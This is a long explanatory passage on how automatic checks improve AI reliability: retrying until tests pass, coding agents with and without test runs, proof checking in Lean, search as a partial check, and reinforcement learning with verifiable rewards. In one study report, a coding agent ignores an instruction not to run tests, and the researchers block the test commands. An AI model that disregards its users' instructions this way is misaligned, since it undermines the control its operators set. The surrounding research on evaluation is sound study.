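The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. In one group of METR's software tasks, GPT-5 always completed about a third and never completed another third. Suppose it has an even chance on the rest and keeps trying every task until tests with an f of 0.1 accept its answer. For its average success rate of 50%, the formula predicts that 91% of the final answers will be right. The true figure would be 64%, because the tests would eventually accept a wrong answer to every task in the third that GPT-5 never completes. Within ten attempts, they would have accepted one on 65% of those tasks.

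*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in solutions that developers collect for training, where sampling many solutions to hard problems lets in more wrong ones. An agent should therefore stop after a limited number of failed attempts.

The formula also assumes that the tests are equally likely to catch any wrong answer. If a model wrongly believes that a shop applies its discount after tax, it may write a program that does so and a test that expects it. More tests reduce f only if they can detect different mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined cases where programs and tests shared a false premise, and the tests were used to choose among 64 candidate programs. It measured how often a wrong program was chosen when a right one was available. Going from 5 tests to 30 made no difference on one benchmark and lowered the rate by only 2.6 points on another.

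### Taking test runs away from coding agents

Lin and colleagues measured how much running code helps by giving three agents the same 200 bug-fixing problems with and without test runs. Half the problems came from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and OpenCode used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. The agents could read and edit files in both conditions.

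| Agent and problems | Solved without test runs | Solved with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% |

For Claude Code and Codex, test runs added 1.25 points on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction not to run tests, so the team blocked the test commands and repeated its Verified trial. Claude Code then solved 63% of the problems, compared with 67% when it had unlimited runs. Each comparison used only 100 problems, so a benefit of several points is still possible.

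The agents' own tests were poor at catching wrong fixes. Lin and colleagues looked at problems that an agent failed both with and without test runs, and where it had run tests after editing. At least one of those runs had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex, even though the fix failed the official tests. If f were 0.8, the formula would raise a success rate of 64% to only 69%. The true f is probably lower, because this group leaves out mistakes that the agents found and corrected, and one passing run may cover only part of a fix.

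The choice of problems may also hide some of the benefit of running code. Most bugs in SWE-bench Verified are quick to fix, and leading models have seen some of the solutions in training. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen's training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but the projects had published the fixes earlier. Running code could matter more for long, unfamiliar tasks, or for work such as speeding up a program, where the agent has to measure the result.

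Better tests seem to help. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) let the agent run tests throughout and varied only how much it had to reason about the code. When the agent had to work out the inputs and expected outputs before writing tests, the share of problems it solved rose from 61% to 68%. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which grades tests partly by whether they catch deliberately broken code, reports that writing more tests is not enough. Better models wrote fewer tests and aimed them at specific gaps.

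### Error messages in formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts no invalid proofs, so researchers can use it to study the value of error messages without counting wrong answers as correct. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took problems that two models had failed and gave each model four more attempts, varying the information in the prompt about the earlier failure.

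| Contents of the prompt, besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of the failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 26–27 | 12–16 |

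Qwen solved more than twice as many problems when it saw its failed proof with the error message than when it saw the proof alone. A message from another problem helped much less, so the message's content mattered. But Qwen did no better with the proof and message than when it was asked to start again, which also took a much shorter prompt. Adding the message didn't help DeepSeek-Prover, which did far worse than when it started again.

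Including the failed proof in the prompt did harm because the models copied it. DeepSeek-Prover repeated its failed proof in 61% of attempts when the prompt contained that proof. When Li and Li replaced it with a failed proof of another theorem, the rate fell to 2%, and the number of solved problems rose from 14 to 33.

Most of Qwen's gain came from 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from Lean 3, an older version of the language. It solved 25 of these with the error message and 8 without it. On the other 117 problems, the message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15. Error messages may therefore be particularly good at correcting outdated facts a model learned in training, such as a function name that has changed. They are less help to a model that doesn't know how to prove the theorem.

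In a longer trial with 11 problems per model, each run allowed up to 64 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 25% of runs when it could see its earlier failures and their error messages, and in 75% when every attempt started afresh. Qwen succeeded in 45% and 63% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models are small, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, so leading models may be better at using the messages. Training could also help, since *Compile to Compress* (2026) observes that different failed proofs with the same error message often need similar corrections, which gives a model a pattern to learn.

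Checking each proof with Lean was still essential, because it showed when a fresh attempt had succeeded. In a domain without a reliable checker, a user who asked for 64 answers would still have to find the right one.

### Self-correction without outside information

A model can also review its own answer without running anything. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models were poor at correcting their reasoning this way, and Li and Li still describe it as difficult. The model reviews the answer with the same parameters that produced it, so it may well make the same mistake again. In the formula, f is close to 1 for any error encoded as true in those parameters.

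Outside information can help even if it doesn't include the answer. Li and Li cite 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues, in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the mistake was, and a 2026 study by Krishnamurthi and Flatt, in which more detailed error messages improved code corrections. But Verma found in 2026 that small models stuck closely to their failed code, and that execution results gave no clear advantage over simply telling them it had failed. Two 2026 studies by Iscan reached conflicting results on whether the content of the feedback matters.

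Self-review can still help if the model checks its answer with a different method from the one that produced it. For example, it can substitute its solution back into an equation, which may expose an algebra mistake, but it has no comparable way to check an obscure poet's birthday.

### Search and citation look-up as partial checks

When answers can't be run, a search engine or database can partly replace a checker. Searching before answering can raise p by supplying facts, as Wikipedia passages did for rare questions in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment. Searching afterwards can lower f by exposing statements that don't match any source.

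How much a search lowers f depends on what it compares. A program that checked only whether each paper existed would accept 83 of the 100 references that Niimi obtained from GPT-4.1, although only 15 of those 83, or 18%, were completely correct. Comparing the authors, journal and page numbers as well would catch most of the remaining errors. A program can do this reliably, like the service that Smith and colleagues used.

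A real, correctly cited paper may still not support the claim it is cited for. Legal databases can confirm that a case exists and contains a particular quotation, and some also list later decisions that overruled it. But someone has to read the judgment to decide whether it applies to a client's situation. A second model could read it, but may share the first one's misunderstandings, as in *Verification Trap*.

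Search also works least well for the facts that models are least likely to recall correctly. If a search for a supposedly famous Supreme Court decision finds nothing, the model almost certainly invented it, but a search for a small town's planning rule may find nothing because the rule isn't online. And if outdated medical advice is still on the web, a search can seem to confirm a model's error by finding the same advice the model learned in training.

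### What passing the tests leaves out

Even in programming, running the code checks only part of the work. Tests usually compare a program's outputs with expected ones, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that they are less comprehensive than proof checkers. They seldom show whether another programmer could understand the code or change it safely. METR's reviewers would have rejected many changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

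FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers separated the requirements a change must meet to be accepted from those that only count against it if unmet. Hidden tests check that the code works. Other programs check that the agent has not changed unrelated files and that its new tests fail on the original code, since a test that passes with the bug present cannot detect it. A language model grades style and readability.

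One task asked for a new function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed text was the same either way, so no test of the output could have revealed the problem. If someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of that warning would be saved. The solution failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement.

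Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking requirements than the previous version, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another. An agent that tests only the part described will see its tests pass and stop too early. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

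Under that scoring, a solution that fails any blocking requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for the requirements they meet, so the overall score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Since no solution can score above 100%, Fable 5.2 must have met every blocking requirement in at least 49.1% of its attempts. The overall score doesn't show how many of the failures were broken programs and how many were working ones that a maintainer would refuse.

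Maintainers can also miss problems. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers found unusual cases that the original handled wrongly. In one project, an automated audit found a security flaw in code the maintainers had already merged.

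## Training on answers that can be checked automatically

The tests a coding agent uses to find its mistakes can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Fixing a program after a failed test improves only that program, whereas RLVR changes the model's parameters and so affects every later answer.

### One training step

Much of the published work uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A trained reward model scored the answers in that paper, and RLVR puts a checker in its place. One step works like this:

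1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average to get the answer's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

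The advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will produce a group with both right and wrong answers in about 90% of cases. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups contain no right answer. Pretraining therefore has to enable the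 model to solve a problem often enough to produce mixed groups before RLVR can help much.

GRPO also limits how much one step can change the probability of any token, a technique called *clipping*. Many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

### Why checkable tasks might improve fastest

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this the "verifier's law" and lists five conditions that make training easier:

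- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked by quality, and don't just pass or fail.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking an essay's facts may take longer than writing the essay, and finding out whether a new diet works takes years. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by writing something in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a programming problem.

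Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to check, and models have solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. As a result, there are few benchmarks of hard-to-check work for comparison, so this evidence is consistent with the law but is not a very strong test of it.

In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy expressed a similar view in *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025). He argues that older software automated tasks that people could specify, while neural networks automate tasks that people can verify. The model has to be able to practise the task, so the task must be *resettable* (the model can start again), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automated process can score each attempt). Karpathy therefore expects models to improve quickly at mathematics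 and code, and more slowly at creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense and real-world context.

In April 2026 Karpathy added a second factor, what laboratories choose to train on. The *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an edited transcript of a talk, describes the combination as "verifiable" plus "labs care". Code is checkable and earns money, so laboratories build many training environments for it. They leave out many other checkable tasks because those tasks are worth less. As an example of failure outside what laboratories train on, Karpathy describes a model that could restructure a 100,000-line codebase and still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed.

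This makes the account more realistic but also harder to refute. If models do badly at a checkable task, one can always suppose that no laboratory trained them on it, and outsiders can't see the training mix. Karpathy's other example, the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fits a different explanation better. He attributes it to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the pretraining text, and pretraining doesn't use a checker.

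Reliability also looks more uneven than it is because people are judging different products. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks many sceptics have tried only a free chatbot or its voice mode, while the enthusiasts pay for the best models and use them for programming.

Factual questions expose a gap in both versions of the argument. A question such as which county contained a particular Arkansas farm has one agreed answer, and a program can check responses to it instantly and repeatedly. But rewards help little if the model has never read the answer. Eight blind guesses at a birthday would include the right date about 2% of the time, and rewarding the correct guess would teach the model nothing about the next person's birthday. RLVR should therefore help much more with systematic questions, such as sums, than with arbitrary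 facts.

### Measured gains in mathematics and code

*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems. The problems used in this training came only from those two collections, but scores on two other mathematics tests also rose, by 4.2 and 6.4 points.

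RLVR itself can produce larger gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, by 29.1 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems.

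The published figures for code are less complete. Yue and colleagues compared two programming models with the models they were trained from and found the same pattern as in mathematics, with the trained models succeeding more often on a single attempt. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), reports that SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the human-verified SWE-bench problems, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. SWE-RL's reward came from comparing the model's code change with the one the project had actually made, without running tests. The survey gives no score from before the training, so the size of the gain is unclear.

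Results like these convinced laboratories. Karpathy wrote in December 2025 that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" of training that year (reposted by Willison, 2025). It is less clear how much of the current leading models' ability comes from RLVR, because the controlled comparisons mostly use open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### New ability or better odds

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR teaches a model almost nothing new and mainly makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead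 at 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has tripled the model's success on problem A and removed the rare approach that sometimes solved problem B. Yue and colleagues observed both effects in one training run, where the share of problems solved on a single attempt kept rising while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They also found that the base models assigned high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote, though they checked this on only two contest problems.

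*Distillation*, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model outperformed its base model however many attempts both had. This suggests that a weaker model learns new methods more readily from a stronger one than from its own practice.

With enough attempts, a base model could reach the right number through bad reasoning, which would inflate its score. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions by hand. The base model had occasionally reached the right answer on 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. The same was true for five of six questions from the much harder AIME 2024 contest. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by accident.

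Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses matter more than this suggests. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. To judge the reasoning, they had an 8-billion-parameter model check it several times. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data cutoff.

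They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the flawed ones. In a large group, a sound solution then has an average advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker evaluates only the answer. If flawed solutions reached the right answer 80% of the time, the average advantage of sound ones would shrink to about +0.21.

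Under the same formula, once every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, and training stops correcting any remaining bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they repeated the training. The model learned to answer most of the easier problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws.

Wen and colleagues' results were also uneven. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because all its training problems had whole-number answers and many of Minerva's don't. On two easier tests, the base model solved most problems within a few attempts, which left little to gain. A small judge model could also give higher marks to trained models' solutions because they are written more fully, although the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

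Other groups report that longer or different training does add ability. A review by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cites a study in which prolonged training produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. In another study, rewarding unlikely correct answers more heavily improved theorem proving when the model was allowed many attempts. Yue and colleagues' finding may therefore hold only for short training runs with ordinary rewards.

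The dispute matters less for reliability than for predicting how capable AI can become. Someone who asks a legal or medical question usually gets one answer and couldn't pick the correct one out of 256. A model whose success rate rises from 30% to 90% is far more useful to that person, whether or not the ability was there before. If the sceptics are right, though, RLVR can make a model reliable only in domains where pretraining has already supplied most of the ability, and differences in training text explain more of the variation in reliability between domains.

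### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a checker improves a model by telling right answers from wrong ones, rewards that ignore correctness should do nothing. Shao and colleagues tried several, with these results on MATH-500:

| Reward given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
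| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In the first version of Shao and colleagues' paper, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards generally failed with Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, so the effect depends on what a model learned before RLVR began.

Qwen's mathematics model often reasons by writing a short computer program, even when it cannot run the program, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it writes one. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such programs from about 65% to more than 90%. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this increase to clipping, which can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do even when the rewards carry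 no information. Training would then make a habit that helps with mathematics more common, even if the checker's results played no part.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the importance of clipping. It argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and that the model learns little from the rewards themselves.

Leaked test questions are another possibility. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem's text and checked whether they could still give the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly but none from AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in its training text. A Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when models were trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which they could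 not have seen before, only accurate rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Leaks can't be the only explanation, however, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards with OLMo on freshly generated arithmetic. The experiment used two saved copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining on mostly web text and one from after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later copy gained 13.7.

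Results varied widely between runs. With answers from the earlier copy, the later copy's score rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but by only 4.5 points on average. Identifying the best run requires checking answers, so in practice random rewards don't remove the need for a checker.

Another of their experiments used random tokens as the questions. The accuracy of a later copy of OLMo still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had evidently learned more arithmetic than it normally used, and almost any training in the right setting could sometimes lead the model to use it.

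Training Qwen with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than training it with random ones. A study that reports a large gain from training Qwen on older mathematics problems therefore hasn't shown that the checker caused the gain. It also needs to compare the result with training on random rewards, and preferably to test a second family of models.

### Unequal budgets and small tests

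Some reported gains also depend on how researchers ran the comparison. Tu and colleagues describe papers that allowed the trained model many attempts per problem and the base model only one or a few. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning has really improved a model's reasoning, the model should at least beat its base version when the base version gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

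Tu and colleagues checked how fragile the published scores were by retesting several trained models with the same settings and averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B, AIME 2025 | 67.4% | 66.0% |
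| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

The first of these models lost almost 16 points, while others barely moved or did better. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than three points, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random variation and sampling settings alone can shift a score by three to five points. The table compares reported scores with retested ones and doesn't include base models, so it is stronger evidence that the measurements are unreliable than that RLVR has no benefit.

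Tu and colleagues conclude that RLVR works in domains with checkable answers but that its headline gains are often overstated. The gap that Wen and colleagues found on AIME 2025 supports the conclusion that RLVR works, since leaked questions can't explain it. Leaks also can't explain the proofs of open problems that models produced in 2026, because no training text contained those proofs. These results leave little doubt that the models' mathematical ability is real, but they don't show how much of it came from RLVR rather than better pretraining or longer reasoning.

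### What reward training does to "I don't know"

A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model guesses at a factual question seven times and abstains once, and two of the guesses are right. The abstention gets the same advantage as the five wrong guesses, −0.58, so training makes abstaining less likely. Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks also favor guessing over abstaining, but here the scores are used directly to update the model's parameters.

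OpenAI reported a prominent example in its April 2025 system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while its predecessor o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more right and more wrong ones. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% without a definite answer and o3 only 8%. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26, so o3 was slightly less dependable by this measure even though it answered more questions correctly.

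The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues come closer to isolating it by using models whose training is better known. They counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, and measured accuracy on the questions that all the models in a family had attempted. They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

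| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B (reinforcement learning) | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Abstentions nearly vanished in both families. In the Qwen models, accuracy on the shared questions did not improve, and imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was enough to cause the drop in abstentions. Training without reinforcement learning can therefore also make a model abstain less, although the imitating model may have learned this from a teacher that abstained less because of reinforcement learning. Graders also count a reply as "not attempted" when they cannot extract an answer from it, so some of the drop could reflect tidier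 formatting.

DeepSeek-R1 is the more encouraging case, since it was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions both models attempted. Its accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted. Whether R1 is more reliable than V3 depends on how much harm its wrong answers to those additional questions do.

Developers can change the incentive by changing the reward. If a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores zero, the abstention's advantage in the example above rises from −0.58 to +0.44, while the wrong guesses get −0.73 and the right ones +1.60. In a group with six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.90. Abstaining has a positive advantage when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, the same 50% threshold as on AA-Omniscience.

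By 2026, some developers had clearly found a way to combine strong reasoning with restraint. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in 2025, while Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% in 2026, and changes to the test's questions could hardly explain that difference. Tu and colleagues describe reward schemes that score sound citations and well-judged refusals as well as correct answers, and companies may be using something similar. Some have gone less far than others. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

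## What training does for tasks with no automatic checker

No program can decide whether a legal memo gives a client good advice, so developers can't use RLVR to train a model on such work directly. Training could still help if skills that a model learns on checkable problems carry over to other tasks, or if developers find a substitute for the checker.

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much progress on those problems will improve performance on other tasks. She guessed that automatic grading would spread to some new domains, but only to a small part of what people want AI to do. She also guessed that enough skill would carry over from those domains for small, hand-made training sets to cover much of the rest.

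Toner also points out that a question with a definite answer isn't always easy to check. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a series of reactions will produce a particular chemical, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem written to a list of formal rules has no single correct version, but a program can check whether the poem follows the rules. In law and medicine, exam questions have answer keys, but advice to a particular client or patient does not.

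### Carry-over between domains

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on tests from the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 on tests from other domains. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they had trained on.

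Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on coding tests. They lost 0.3 points on tests of law, medicine, finance and checking statements against tables.

These models came from different developers, who used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a single model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 coding problems and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. Mathematics training improved both mathematics and coding, but mathematics and coding training each lowered scores in law, medicine and the other knowledge-heavy domains. The third copy got better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge-heavy tests, even though its training resembled those tests most.

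Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Mathematics and programming proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. The results also fit the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts, since a model can't learn what a statute says by practicing algebra.

The losses are less certain than the lack of gains. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere when the team repeated the mathematics training on it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have had less general skill left to gain. Some scores also seem to reflect formatting failures. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score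 about 33%, so the grading program probably couldn't find an answer in most replies before or after the training.

Formatting may also explain a result that seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics, code or logic puzzles, and found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often hurt programming. The table gives the results for the base model. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

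| Training | MATH500 | Puzzles | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 9.1% | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Contest mathematics | 76.0% | 24.1% | 82.0% | 39.2% |
| Countdown | 67.2% | 21.1% | 23.8% | 35.4% |

Training on contest mathematics lowered the average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%, but HumanEval rose 12 points while MBPP fell 26. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so a real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. One difference is that the MBPP prompts began with three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. The team found elsewhere that scores can drop severely when the prompt format in testing differs from the one used in training.

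Countdown training lowered both coding scores. It may have damaged the model's coding ability, or it may have made the model too used to one form of answer. The version already trained to follow instructions lost only 2 points on average after the same training. After training on code, that version improved from 69% to 72% on MATH500, while the base model fell from 56% to 51%. The researchers attribute the base model's losses partly to rigid formatting, which made its answers hard to extract.

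In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found more carry-over from one kind of task to another. They built more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, although the model remained poor at games. The largest loss was 2.3 points, on a set of visual puzzles written out as text.

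Training on the generated mathematics problems also raised the Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points, but a Llama model gained only 1.1. Shao and colleagues found a similar difference between Qwen and Llama models when they trained with random rewards. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from using abilities it already had.

All three studies found that skill can carry over between different kinds of formal problem. Their results differ on whether mathematics training helps programming, though much of the difference may come from prompts and answer formats. Only Hu and colleagues tested law and medicine, and they found no general benefit there. Even their legal and medical tests had answer keys, so none of these studies shows how training affects work that has no definite answer.

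### Training on conversations instead of mathematics

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, included open-ended conversation in their tests. They separately varied the prompts a model practised on and the way its answers earned rewards, which earlier comparisons had changed together.

Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were contest mathematics problems, questions on many subjects found on the web, or ordinary chat requests, such as recommending affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. For mathematics, the reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with a key or from a reward model, which scores replies by learned human preferences without using a reference answer. For the web questions, it came from a small verifier model or the same reward model. Chat requests have no answer key, so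 only the reward model could score them.

Two benchmarks measured the trained model's conversational ability. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a judge model prefers the trained model's replies to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
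| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

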